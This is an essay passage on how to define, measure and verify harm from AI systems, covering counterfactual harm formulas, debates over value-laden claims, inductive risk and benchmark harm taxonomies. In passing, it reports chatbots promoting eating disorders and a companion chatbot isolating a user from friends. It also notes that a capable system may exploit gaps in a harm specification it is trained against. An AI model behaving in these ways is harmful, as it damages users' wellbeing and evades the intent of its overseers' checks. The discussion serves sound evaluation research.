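$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

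Here $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and $U$ is the affected person's utility. The formula weights each shortfall by its probability, given what actually happened. The maximum turns negative values into zero, so a case in which the default would have been worse cannot cancel out a case in which it would have been better. To find the expected harm before acting, we average over the possible outcomes:

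$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]=\sum_{y}P(y\mid a,x)\,h(a,x,y)$$

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Let recovery have a utility of 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. For 1,000 patients on each treatment:

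| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 200 | 200 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |

The third row gives the harm. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 200 patients, half of whom would have recovered on their own, so its expected harm is 0.1 per patient. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 300 lives in both columns. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Anyone who looks only at expected utility will therefore be indifferent between the treatments, but according to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

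The figure of 100 depends on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. If all 200 allergic patients would have died of the disease anyway, treatment 2 causes no harm on this definition. If all of them would have recovered, it harms all 200. The recovery rates are the same in each case, and no patient can be observed both with and without the drug, so a trial that measures only recovery rates, however large, cannot show which case is true. Researchers need a causal model of how the drug works, or at least evidence about who has the allergy.

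### Agents that maximise expected utility

Richens, Beard and Thompson use this definition to warn about how developers train AI systems. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. In the example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 saves as many people without harming anyone. They prove that if an agent maximises the user's expected utility, the environment can always change so that a strictly harmful action is among the agent's best options.

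The theorem assumes one agent taking a single action, with no hidden factor influencing both the action and the outcome. The change must affect how outcomes depend on actions. The user must also care enough about outcomes that the choice of action does not always outweigh them. A patient who would rather be treated and die than go untreated and live would violate this condition.

For an agent that maximises the user's expected utility, the theorem concerns only how the agent breaks ties. If the agent has picked an action with the highest expected utility, any alternative that makes this action strictly harmful must have the same expected utility. The agent would still need a causal model to break such ties in favour of less harm.

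A more worrying companion theorem covers any objective that scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome, including scores learned from human feedback. If the condition on the user's preferences holds for the default and two other actions, some change in the environment will make the objective favour a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. This theorem does not require a tie. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that chooses drug doses and avoids variable outcomes. If untreated patients' outcomes come to vary widely and higher doses reduce the variation, the agent picks a dose that is less beneficial and more harmful than the one with the highest expected utility. Neither theorem gives the probability of such a change.

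They propose that the agent maximise utility minus a penalty for harm, $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. They prove that this objective never favours a strictly harmful action if $\lambda$ is above zero. They also tried it on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They found that a dose below the one with the greatest effect could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. If that holds up outside the model, it is a strong practical argument for calculating harm separately. But someone has to choose $\lambda$, which means judging how much benefit to give up to avoid harm.

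### The dispute over the baseline

Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, while Richens, Beard and Thompson calculate 0% and 10%. The figures differ because Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once. Of every 1,000 patients given treatment 1, 200 die. Treatment 2 would have cured 160 of them (80%), so those 160 count as harmed. The 20% for treatment 2 matches the 200 patients in 1,000 whom the drug kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

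Richens and colleagues object that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those 160 patients, not harmful to them. People usually talk about the side effects of medicines this way. But if a patient died after treatment 1 when treatment 2 was also available, the family could reasonably compare the outcome with treatment 2. Both percentages are correct, but they measure harm against different baselines.

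Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also criticise the use of a default action, because it implies that an agent who takes the default can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did not harm the patient, which seems clearly wrong. The reply is that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the approved action. No action is worse than itself, so anyone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug. This is convincing, but the person asking has to know which comparison she wants.

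Richens, Beard and Thompson have counterexamples of their own. In one, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so he dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of his death and as harm. In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss a simpler case of this kind and concede that actual causation "is not yet a fully solved problem". They set the case aside because the difficulty concerns causation in general, not harm in particular.

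Another counterexample is aimed at the default utility. Alice steals money from Bob's account, and a colleague who feels sorry for him replaces it, so Bob ends up with the amount he started with. If that amount is the default, H1 fails, and under the definition Alice did not harm him. The theft counts as harm only if the default is set higher than any amount Bob ever had.

Richens et al. classify Alice's theft as harm by counting only its direct effect on Bob and ignoring its effect on the colleague. Beckers et al. object that choosing which effects to count gives modellers too much freedom to get the answer they want. The same objection applies to choosing a default utility, so both approaches still require judgement. A default action seems easier to use for testing chatbots, because evaluators can specify another reply, or no chatbot at all, and study what happens to people in each case.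 They can also apply it to quantities that vary continuously, such as doses. By contrast, the rival definition requires a search through alternative actions and combinations of fixed facts, which quickly becomes impractical in large models.

### Young's argument that no specification is complete

Both groups assume that someone can write down the relevant utilities and defaults. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of harm can be complete. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let $O$ be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let $S$ be the specification given to an AI system. The entropy $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information $I(O;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes.

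Young's premises are that harm is external to the system and that it is ambiguous or depends on context, which Young expresses as $H(O) > 0$. The conclusion is that

$$I(O;S) < H(O)$$

Some uncertainty about harm remains no matter how good the learning algorithm is or how large the dataset is. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source.

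As stated, the premises do not establish the conclusion. Positive entropy does not require ambiguity. If half of all packages weigh more than a kilogram, the answer to "Is this package over a kilogram?" has an entropy of one bit, yet a scale can settle every case. The data processing inequality shows only that a specification cannot contain more information about harm than the data behind it, and those data might settle every case. The strict inequality has to come from the claim that harm is external, in the sense that no specification can ever settle every case. That claim may be true, and the disputes about Batman and Joan give it some support, but it is very close to what Young set out to prove.

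The argument also assumes there is one truth about harm that a specification could miss. If Joan's sister and the chatbot company have different values, they may disagree about what $O$ is. If lawmakers stipulate a definition of harm, such as losing half of one's contact with friends, a specification can match it exactly.

Even if Young is right, partial specifications can be good enough for testing. Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio $I(O;S)/H(O)$, which makes sense only if some incomplete specifications are better than others. Suppose half of a set of replies are harmful and a policy classifies 90% of each half correctly. The policy then removes about 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about whether a reply is harmful, so the ratio is 0.53. Whether the policy is adequate depends on which replies it gets wrong. A policy that fails only on cases like Joan's could still be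 an excellent test for instructions on poisoning people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. An incomplete definition is riskier as a goal than as a test, since a capable system may find outcomes that score well only because the definition omits something. Developers who train a model against their own harm test turn the test into a goal, which makes its gaps matter much more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives the minimum amount of information a reward function must contain about the true reward for an agent to reach a given level of safety. This result concerns how much information safety requires, not whether the specification is complete, though the minimum can be very large under the paper's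 assumptions.

Young proposes physically limiting what machines can do, for example by capping a robot's force or speed in hardware. That could prevent some injuries without a complete definition of harm, but it would not have stopped the Friday reply.

### Applying the definitions to Joan

Later formal work requires the same two inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for proving that AI systems meet safety specifications, starts from the default-utility definition and takes the default as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm relative to a baseline decision and assumes that experiments track a utility with two possible values.

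Suppose the company scores Joan's life from 0 to 10. It gives her 6 as things are, 5 if she had never used a chatbot, and 7 if the chatbot had encouraged her to see her friends. The formula gives a harm of zero if the default action is no chatbot, and a harm of 1 if the default is the encouraging chatbot. A default utility of 5 or 7 leads to the same two verdicts, provided the chatbot's replies caused the difference.

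Joan's sister, who thinks friendship matters more than Joan's reported happiness, might give Joan's present life a 4. By her scores, the chatbot harmed Joan even compared with no chatbot at all. She and the company could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the utilities and the default, which are both inputs to the formulas.

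## Whether claims that rest on values can be verified

People who doubt that anyone can test for harm often say that harm is subjective. They may mean any of four things, each with different consequences for checking a claim of harm.

### Four meanings of "subjective"

Some people call a harm subjective because it is a mental state, such as loneliness or fear. Nobody else can feel a person's loneliness, but others can study it through what the person says, how they sleep and how often they call people. These signs can mislead, as signs of pain sometimes mislead doctors. Still, whether someone is lonely is a question of fact, and an evaluator who thinks loneliness is unimportant can investigate it as well as anyone else.

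Harm can also be subjective because how bad it is depends on what the victim wants. When the vegan unknowingly eats animal products, even an evaluator who eats meat can find out what she wants and what was in the meal. But if the victim's wants have changed, as Joan's may have, deciding which ones count is a value judgement.

Whether something counts as harm may also depend on the values of whoever is judging it. Joan's sister and the chatbot company disagree about how much friendship matters, and watching Joan for longer would not settle that disagreement. A third party could check only whether her case meets a standard that somebody has chosen.

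Observers may also differ because they lack facts. The sister may not have read the messages, and the company may not have seen the calendar. If they exchange this evidence and then agree, their disagreement came from missing facts rather than different values. It makes sense to rule this out first, since some of the disagreement between raters also comes from missing facts.

### The sceptical argument

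Only the dependence on the classifier's values threatens verification in principle. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Whether someone was harmed depends on a value judgement.
2. Nobody can verify a value judgement.
3. If a claim depends on something that nobody can verify, then nobody can verify the claim.
4. Therefore, nobody can verify that someone was harmed.

The argument is valid if "depends" means the same thing throughout. But its conclusion is hard to believe, because it implies that a coroner cannot establish that a poisoned man was harmed. So probably either at least one premise is false or "depends" changes meaning during the argument.

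### Thick concepts and mixed claims

There is good reason to think that harm depends on value judgements, because it looks like a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term for concepts such as courage and kindness. Calling someone cruel, for example, describes how she treats others and also condemns her, whereas calling her bad only condemns her. Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated. They are hard to separate in "cruel". If the word meant "causes pain", it would apply to dentists, and narrowing the definition to "causes needless pain" requires a value judgement about which pain is needless.

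*Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, argues that intelligence and health are also thick concepts. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian mention a dissenting view that the evaluation comes from how people use such words and is not part of their meaning. This disagreement matters less for harm, because an effect on someone's well-being is adverse only if it is bad for that person.

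Alexandrova also has a name for scientific claims of this type. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a hypothesis mixed if it meets two conditions:

- It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
- The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person.)

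One of Alexandrova's examples of a mixed claim is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. "Companion chatbots harm lonely users" is also a mixed claim. In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science* (2017), Alexandrova points out that researchers who ask whether positive emotions sometimes harm us already presuppose a notion of well-being. Claims about risk also depend on values. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition in which risk concerns consequences for "something that humans value".

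However, a claim can depend on values in two ways. It can contain an evaluation, or it can use a descriptive definition that people chose because of their values. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, notes that a hypothesis of the second kind can also meet Alexandrova's definition. For example, England's public health agency at first counted every death after a positive Covid test as a Covid death, even if the person had recovered and died in a car crash months later. An official explained that the agency had chosen this definition to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. It later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Both definitions are purely descriptive, but the agency chose them for practical and moral reasons. Similarly, doctors define obesity as a body mass index above 30, which depends only on weight and height,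 but they chose the cut-off to identify people at high risk of ill health.

### Where the argument fails

The Covid count shows that people can verify a claim even when it depends on something unverifiable. A statistician who thinks the 28-day rule is absurd can still check whether thirty people died within 28 days of a positive test. Likewise, a speed limit reflects a judgement about how to balance safety against convenience, but a driver who thinks the limit is far too low can still check the speed that a camera recorded. In both cases, values influence the definition, but the claim is about deaths or speeds.

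The premise that claims resting on values cannot be verified is more plausible when the evaluation is part of the claim. Suppose Joan's sister says that the chatbot made Joan's life worse, and she means really worse, not just worse on some index. To verify this, someone would have to show that Joan's lost evenings with friends matter more than the comfort she got from the chatbot. The sceptical argument therefore has some force against the sister's claim, if nobody can verify value judgements.

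That premise is too sweeping. Lewens, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argues that ethical reasoning is more disciplined than wishful thinking. If scientists want to justify using rats in a vaccine study, it is relevant that the vaccine would help many people and that the rats would suffer little, but not that the researchers are bored. Facts can also change people's values. Alexandrova gives the example of developmental psychologists, who came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happens to orphans in institutions. Value judgements can't be deduced from facts alone, but Anderson points out that scientific theories can't be deduced from evidence alone either.

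Still, supporting a value judgement is easier than verifying it. If Joan's sister thinks the chatbot is bad for Joan because it cannot comfort anyone, evidence could prove her wrong. But she may know that it comforts Joan and think friendship matters more. Two reasonable people could hear every argument and still disagree. Hardly anyone would ask for proof that a painful illness is bad for a child, so the sceptic's premise is much less plausible there than in Joan's case.

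Philosophers also disagree about whether there is anything to verify. Realists about value think that some value judgements are true whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. A realist can say that either Joan's sister or the company is mistaken about friendship. But even if there is a truth about how much friendship matters, we may be unable to prove it to someone who disagrees, so realism alone is not enough to answer the sceptic.

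An anti-realist has to deny that a further fact about value makes the sister right, but can still say that some ethical arguments are better than others. Lewens cites Simon Blackburn, an expressivist (someone who thinks moral statements express attitudes), who does not equate careful ethical argument with wishing. Realists and anti-realists can also read mixed claims differently, such as Alexandrova's example that poverty causes heart disease. A realist may take poverty to be a real cause, while an anti-realist may treat the claim as a convenient way of speaking. Both can accept that Joan's calendar is relevant evidence if harm means losing half of one's contact with friends.

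### Appraising and estimating

That conditional claim illustrates a proposal by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel distinguished two kinds of value judgement. People appraise when they endorse an ideal and judge whether something meets it. They characterize when they judge how far something has the features an ideal requires, whether or not they endorse that ideal. For example, a scientist can report that an animal is anaemic according to an agreed definition without saying that anaemia is bad. Nagel thought scientists could in principle limit themselves to characterizing and so keep their science free of values.

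The proposal replaces the claim "the chatbot harmed Joan" with "if harm is a loss of at least half one's contact with friends, the chatbot harmed Joan". Even a hedonist, who defines harm in terms of pleasure and pain, could check the second claim.

Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the definition, and she considers ways a follower of Nagel might try to keep this choice out of science. Scientists could use whatever their community means by "well-being", but people within a community disagree, and any method of resolving their disagreement relies on values. Scientists could instead test every theory of well-being, but there are too many, including theories on which well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state, so they would have to judge which are plausible enough to test.

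The remaining option is for philosophers or elected politicians to choose the definition and for scientists to do the rest. Alexandrova replies that value judgements recur throughout the research. Someone who studies child well-being, for example, has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Leaving all such decisions to outsiders would also waste what scientists have learned about values from studying the facts. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) similarly argues that every step of an AI evaluation has both technical and normative elements, from choosing a target such as bias to turning it into a metric.

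In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, published in a student journal, Holroyd defends Nagel's proposal. Suppose an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it is strongly correlated with saving. If she states this definition in her conclusion, another economist who defines class by occupation is less likely to misuse the result. She can still argue elsewhere in the article that her definition is the best one. But Holroyd agrees with Alexandrova that choosing a definition involves values.

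Holroyd also discusses Ludwig's objection that the definitions never end. "Contact with friends" requires a definition of "friend", and people may disagree about whether a colleague Joan has lunch with counts as one. Holroyd replies that removing some appraisals is worthwhile even if others remain. That seems right, because researchers need to define a term further only if the people checking their work actually disagree about it.

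Holroyd's case is stronger if the aim is only verification, because conditional claims let people with different values check the same finding, and none of Alexandrova's objections refutes this. But she does show that a verified conditional claim can be useless. For example, a company that defines harm as physical injury could truthfully report that its chatbot had harmed nobody in Joan's position.

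The choice of definition also limits what a study can find. Alexandrova observes that a life-satisfaction questionnaire cannot identify someone who is doing well but complains constantly, and that a measure of pleasure cannot identify a tortured artist who is doing well. Similarly, a study that measures only mood would miss any harm to contented users who have lost their friends.

### Three rules for mixed claims

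Alexandrova concludes that scientists should keep making mixed claims but guard against two dangers. The first is "imposition", when researchers adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The second is "inattention", when researchers fail to notice that they are making a value judgement. Her example of inattention is a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means.

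She proposes three rules. A study that follows them has what she calls procedural objectivity, meaning that the people concerned can trust its values because those values have survived open scrutiny. To apply the rules to companion chatbots, suppose researchers compare users of a chatbot like Joan's with similar users of one that encourages people to see their friends.

The researchers should first state the value judgements in their methods. If they measure well-being by average mood, they should say in their report that they assume well-being means feeling good, and that others would count friendship as part of well-being even when a user does not miss it. Sometimes one sentence is enough. Joan's sister should be equally open about her assumption that friendship matters regardless of how Joan feels.

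Then they should **check whether the finding still holds when people disagree** about those judgements. Each figure in the invented results below compares users of the chatbot like Joan's with users of the other one after a year.

| Measure | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood, from 0 to 10 | 1 point lower | 0.5 points higher |
| Users who say they have the life they want | 12 percentage points fewer | 4 percentage points more |
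| Evenings with friends each month | 3 fewer | 3 fewer |

If the comparison is fair, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all conclude from Study A that users of the chatbot like Joan's were worse off on average. Alexandrova calls this kind of agreement "objectivity on the cheap", because nobody has to settle which theory of well-being is correct. In Study B, the answer depends on the theory, as it can in real research. Alexandrova cites a study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

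For a result like Study B, the researchers should **consult the relevant parties**. Alexandrova recommends deliberative polls, in which a group hears the arguments for each definition and tries to agree on one. The group should include scholars of well-being, the researchers taking the measurements, the officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. A group discussing companion chatbots might have to decide whether a lost friendship counts as a loss if the user does not miss it.

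Some evidence suggests that this kind of consultation can work. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's statistics office asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include, and settled on one that combines feelings with facts such as life expectancy. Alexandrova and Fabian worked with the anti-poverty charity Turn2us to define "thriving" for people in financial hardship. They surveyed 1,550 of the charity's users, then formed a working group of people who had experienced hardship, staff and academics. The group conducted 23 interviews and agreed on a theory, which 12 more people with experience of hardship then scrutinised. But when Alexandrova and Fabian wrote their paper, the group had not yet produced a fully validated scale.

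Many developers would probably find it quicker to define harm themselves. Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers can sometimes justify this, for example when a finding holds on any definition of well-being. But when research is likely to influence policy, they think the people affected should have a say. They define a stakeholder as anyone the research could foreseeably benefit or harm. That definition makes the third rule slightly circular for a study of harm. Joan's friends have lost her company, but whether they should take part depends on whether that loss counts as harm, which is the sort of question the poll is supposed to answer.

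### Criticisms of procedural objectivity

A fair procedure can still endorse a wrong standard. Suppose a town consults its residents carefully, lets everyone speak freely, and concludes that a married woman loses nothing when she stops seeing friends outside her family. A chatbot that isolates wives from their friends would then be harmless by the town's standard. Schroeder asks in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* whether a scientist may veto the public's values if she finds them morally unacceptable, and argues in *Using Democratic Values in Science* (2016) that relying on the public's values places a morally significant burden on certain scientists.

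In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova writes that the legitimacy of the science depends on handling value judgements openly and including the people concerned, not on getting well-being "right", so she can accept that a consultation may get it wrong. This is a reasonable standard for public policy, since governments have to use some definition. But a consultation that meets this standard does not verify the definition it produces. Joan's sister could take part, lose the vote and still be right about friendship. In a review of *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Besser raises the related worry that Alexandrova leaves philosophy a somewhat minimal role and that, for some readers, politics may take over too quickly.

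Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that in practice participation can become a box-ticking exercise or public relations for whoever organises it. A chatbot company that chose the participants would have an incentive to pick satisfied users.

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge uses the history of earthquake measurement to raise a different problem. Seismologists used to rate an earthquake's intensity at each location on scales often designed with local residents. One scale had ten levels, with signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". The signs did not always increase together, so one earthquake could have two different intensities in the same place. Charles Richter's magnitude scale, published in 1935, gave each earthquake a single number, and a later scale tied that number to the physical process at the source. The magnitude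 scales were much better for calculation but of little use for mapping danger, so seismologists eventually revived the intensity scales for that purpose.

Ohnesorge concludes that scientists often cannot both respect stakeholders' values and produce a properly quantitative measure, one on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured. One historical case doesn't show that this happens often, but it does show that it can happen, which should worry anyone who wants to score Joan's well-being from 0 to 10. But verifying harm doesn't always require such a scale. Even if nobody can say how many points a friendship is worth, Joan's friends can confirm how often they see her, just as residents could confirm the effects that the old intensity scales listed.

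### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect how much evidence someone should require before accepting a claim. Richard Rudner explored this issue, called inductive risk, in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas has revived it more recently. Lewens gives the example of a scientist who has to say whether a stretch of coast will collapse within five years. If she wrongly says that it will, people may leave their homes unnecessarily, and if she wrongly says that it won't, people may be injured. The severity of these mistakes helps determine how sure she should be before she announces a conclusion, but it isn't evidence about whether the coast will collapse.

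A simple version of the reasoning can be written as a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a chatbot is harmful on some agreed definition, $F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $M$ the cost of missing a real harm. Calling the chatbot harmful has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and calling it harmless has an expected cost of $pM$. It is therefore better to call it harmful when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

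Suppose the evidence puts the probability that the chatbot is harmful at 50%. If Joan's sister thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, she should call the chatbot harmful at any probability above 20%. If the company thinks a false alarm is four times as bad, because lonely users would lose something that comforts them, it should do so only above 80%. They would reach opposite conclusions even though they agree on the definition and the evidence.

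Inductive risk is therefore different from the problem of mixed claims, where values help determine what counts as harm. It applies even to a claim about a coastline, which can be defined without a value judgement. Alexandrova notes that mixed claims would remain value-laden even if moral considerations played no part in setting the standard of evidence. The two problems can overlap, as when England used a broad definition of a Covid death to guard against undercounting, the more dangerous error.

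Philosophers disagree about how much influence values should have here. Douglas holds that values may help decide whether there is enough evidence for a descriptive claim, but may not count as evidence for it. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues that scientists should minimise, though not exclude, the influence of values from outside science when they accept or reject claims. An evaluator of Joan's chatbot could reduce this influence by publishing the 50% estimate and letting the sister and the company apply their own thresholds. The evaluator would still have to decide when there was enough evidence to publish the estimate.

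## Choosing which harms count and how severe they must be

Before anyone can weigh the evidence about Joan's chatbot, someone has to decide which harms to look for and how bad they must be to count. Evaluators usually work from a list that a committee, company or legislature has already drawn up.

### How people make lists of harms

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, set up a working group to write a standard list of hazards for testing chatbots. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the group was open to anyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers. Its members agreed by consensus on 12 categories, including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and defamation.

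The definitions of these categories contain many value judgements. They allow a chatbot to encourage smoking, because self-harm is not the aim of smoking, but not to encourage disordered eating. Smoking kills far more people each year than suicide does, so the group cannot have drawn this line by counting deaths. A chatbot may demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. It may repeat a damaging falsehood about someone who has been dead for at least 25 years, but not about a living person. The definition does not specify whether it may do so about someone who died ten years ago.

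To rely less on intuition, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) took the categories for *AIR-Bench 2024* from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which extracts 314 types of risk from eight sets of government rules in the EU, the US and China and from 16 company policies. They grouped these risks into 45 broader categories and checked three earlier benchmarks against them. The most comprehensive benchmark covered 71% of the categories. None covered discrimination against protected groups or automated decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan.

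Official documents are a useful source, but they reflect the values of the governments and companies that wrote them. One of the 45 categories is "disrupting social order", and a police chief and a protester may disagree about whether that is always a harm. Yu and colleagues credit the benchmark with making clear whose values define harm, but note that it does not specify what risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks. This method therefore leaves out harms that no government or company has written about.

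*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, reviews existing classifications of AI risk and combines them in a database. Using many classifications protects against any one author's blind spots, but not against those that all the authors share.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, acknowledge that any list of harms contains judgements about what counts as harm and whose harm matters. Their list has more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. To show that it is not arbitrary, they rate the concern that each of 11 ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care, has with each category as direct, indirect, conditional or neutral. They then average the ratings and report statistically significant support for every category.

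The idea is good, and resembles Alexandrova's rule that researchers should check whether a finding still holds when people disagree about values. But the statistics add little. The published figures are consistent with a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (direct) and a test of whether the average is above zero. Khan and Prithula never gave a neutral rating, so every category was bound to pass. A sceptic would ask whether followers of the 11 theories would have given the same ratings.

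### Political persuasion on four lists

The four lists differ even on a fairly simple question, such as whether political persuasion is a harm.

| List | Where the categories come from | Is political persuasion included? |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Consensus in a working group | No. On elections, it covers only advice given without a disclaimer |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Government rules and company policies | Yes, as a separate category |
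| MIT AI Risk Repository | Earlier classifications of risk | Partly, under disinformation and influence at scale |
| Khan and Prithula | Existing literature, checked against ethical theories | Not by name. The nearest types concern manipulation of knowledge or behaviour |

AIR-Bench gives its highest score to a chatbot that refuses to write an advertisement for a political candidate. Zeng and colleagues found that the model Claude 3 Haiku rejected most kinds of request for political persuasion but not requests for political advertisements, and they describe this as a gap. A campaign volunteer would probably find the model's willingness to write advertisements useful, since human copywriters do the same work legally. Someone worried about a flood of cheap, personalised propaganda could reasonably agree with AIR-Bench's scoring.

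These sources also treat Joan's case differently. AILuminate has no category for the Friday reply and tests only single exchanges. Khan and Prithula list both "social isolation" and the loss of family and community bonds. The MIT repository mentions emotional dependence as part of over-reliance on AI.

Even when two lists share a category, the same reply can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a chatbot gives detailed medical advice and adds that the user should see a doctor. The reply passes under AILuminate because it includes that disclaimer, and raters do not consider whether the advice is true. Under AIR-Bench's general scoring rule, a reply that helps with a risky request gets zero even if it includes a disclaimer. AILuminate's rule is easier to apply consistently, because anyone can check for a disclaimer, but it passes dangerous advice that has one and fails sound advice that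 does not.

### How benchmarks treat severity

AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts in each category, and the overall grade depends on the percentage of all replies that break the rules. A reply that encourages the sexual abuse of a child therefore counts as much towards this grade as one that gives legal advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, which helps readers who look beyond the overall grade.

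Most of the grades are relative to a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-performing small models with openly available weights. A chatbot is "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference. If the reference is 2%, a chatbot that breaks the rules in 2.5% of replies is Good. If the reference improves to 1%, the unchanged chatbot becomes "Fair". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, of 0.1%. This system encourages developers to keep improving, but a buyer can't tell from a "Good" grade whether a chatbot's risks are acceptable.

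Khan and Prithula suggest judging severity partly by how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. They rank environmental harm as the least reversible of their 11 categories and financial harm as the most reversible. Harm to relationships comes ninth, because people can sometimes repair them. How much these factors matter depends on the ethical theory. For utilitarians, a longer harm is worse because suffering adds up. Deontologists, who judge acts by whether they respect moral duties, give duration little weight. If the chatbot manipulated Joan, a deontologist could object strongly even if she was back with her friends within a month.

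### The York proposal

Engineers who design aircraft and power stations have traditionally considered only physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), by a group based at the University of York, proposes adding psychological harm for AI systems. It would leave out systemic harm, meaning widespread damage to communities or social structures, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms.

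The York group argues for including psychological harm partly by comparing AI with social media. Evidence linking social media platforms to depression, addiction and disordered eating led lawmakers to rethink online safety, and the group sees similar dangers in AI. They cite a test in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts on the subject. A less obvious example they discuss is Dora, a telephone assistant that carries out routine consultations for Britain's health service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, doctors may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner.

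They also argue that engineers could adapt their existing methods. In a bow-tie diagram, for example, an engineer puts an unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. She then adds measures that would prevent the event or limit the damage. She can list psychological distress among the consequences, alongside physical injury.

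The York group leaves out systemic harm for two reasons. First, such harms are often indirect, take years to develop, and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so safety engineers have no reliable way to estimate the risk. Second, including them would make the word "safety" cover almost everything. The group quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched the word to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

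The York definition of psychological harm deliberately covers any emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration and sadness, because a stricter standard, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, might miss much of what users experience. Few products would count as unsafe for causing mild frustration, since a system is unsafe only if its risk of harm is unacceptable. This approach is sensible, but it leaves open how much distress is acceptable.

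Even this low threshold would probably miss what happened to Joan, because she is not distressed. Her loss of contact with friends is not a systemic harm either, because it affects only a few people. Her sister's complaint therefore fits neither the harm that the York group would add nor the harm that it would leave out.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the best case for a wider scope. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the harm and whatever the method. If the field recognises only engineering methods, funders and governments will neglect harms that those methods cannot handle, and companies could ignore those harms while professing a commitment to safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that harms in different categories can share a cause. For example, language models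 produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because they learned from text containing both.

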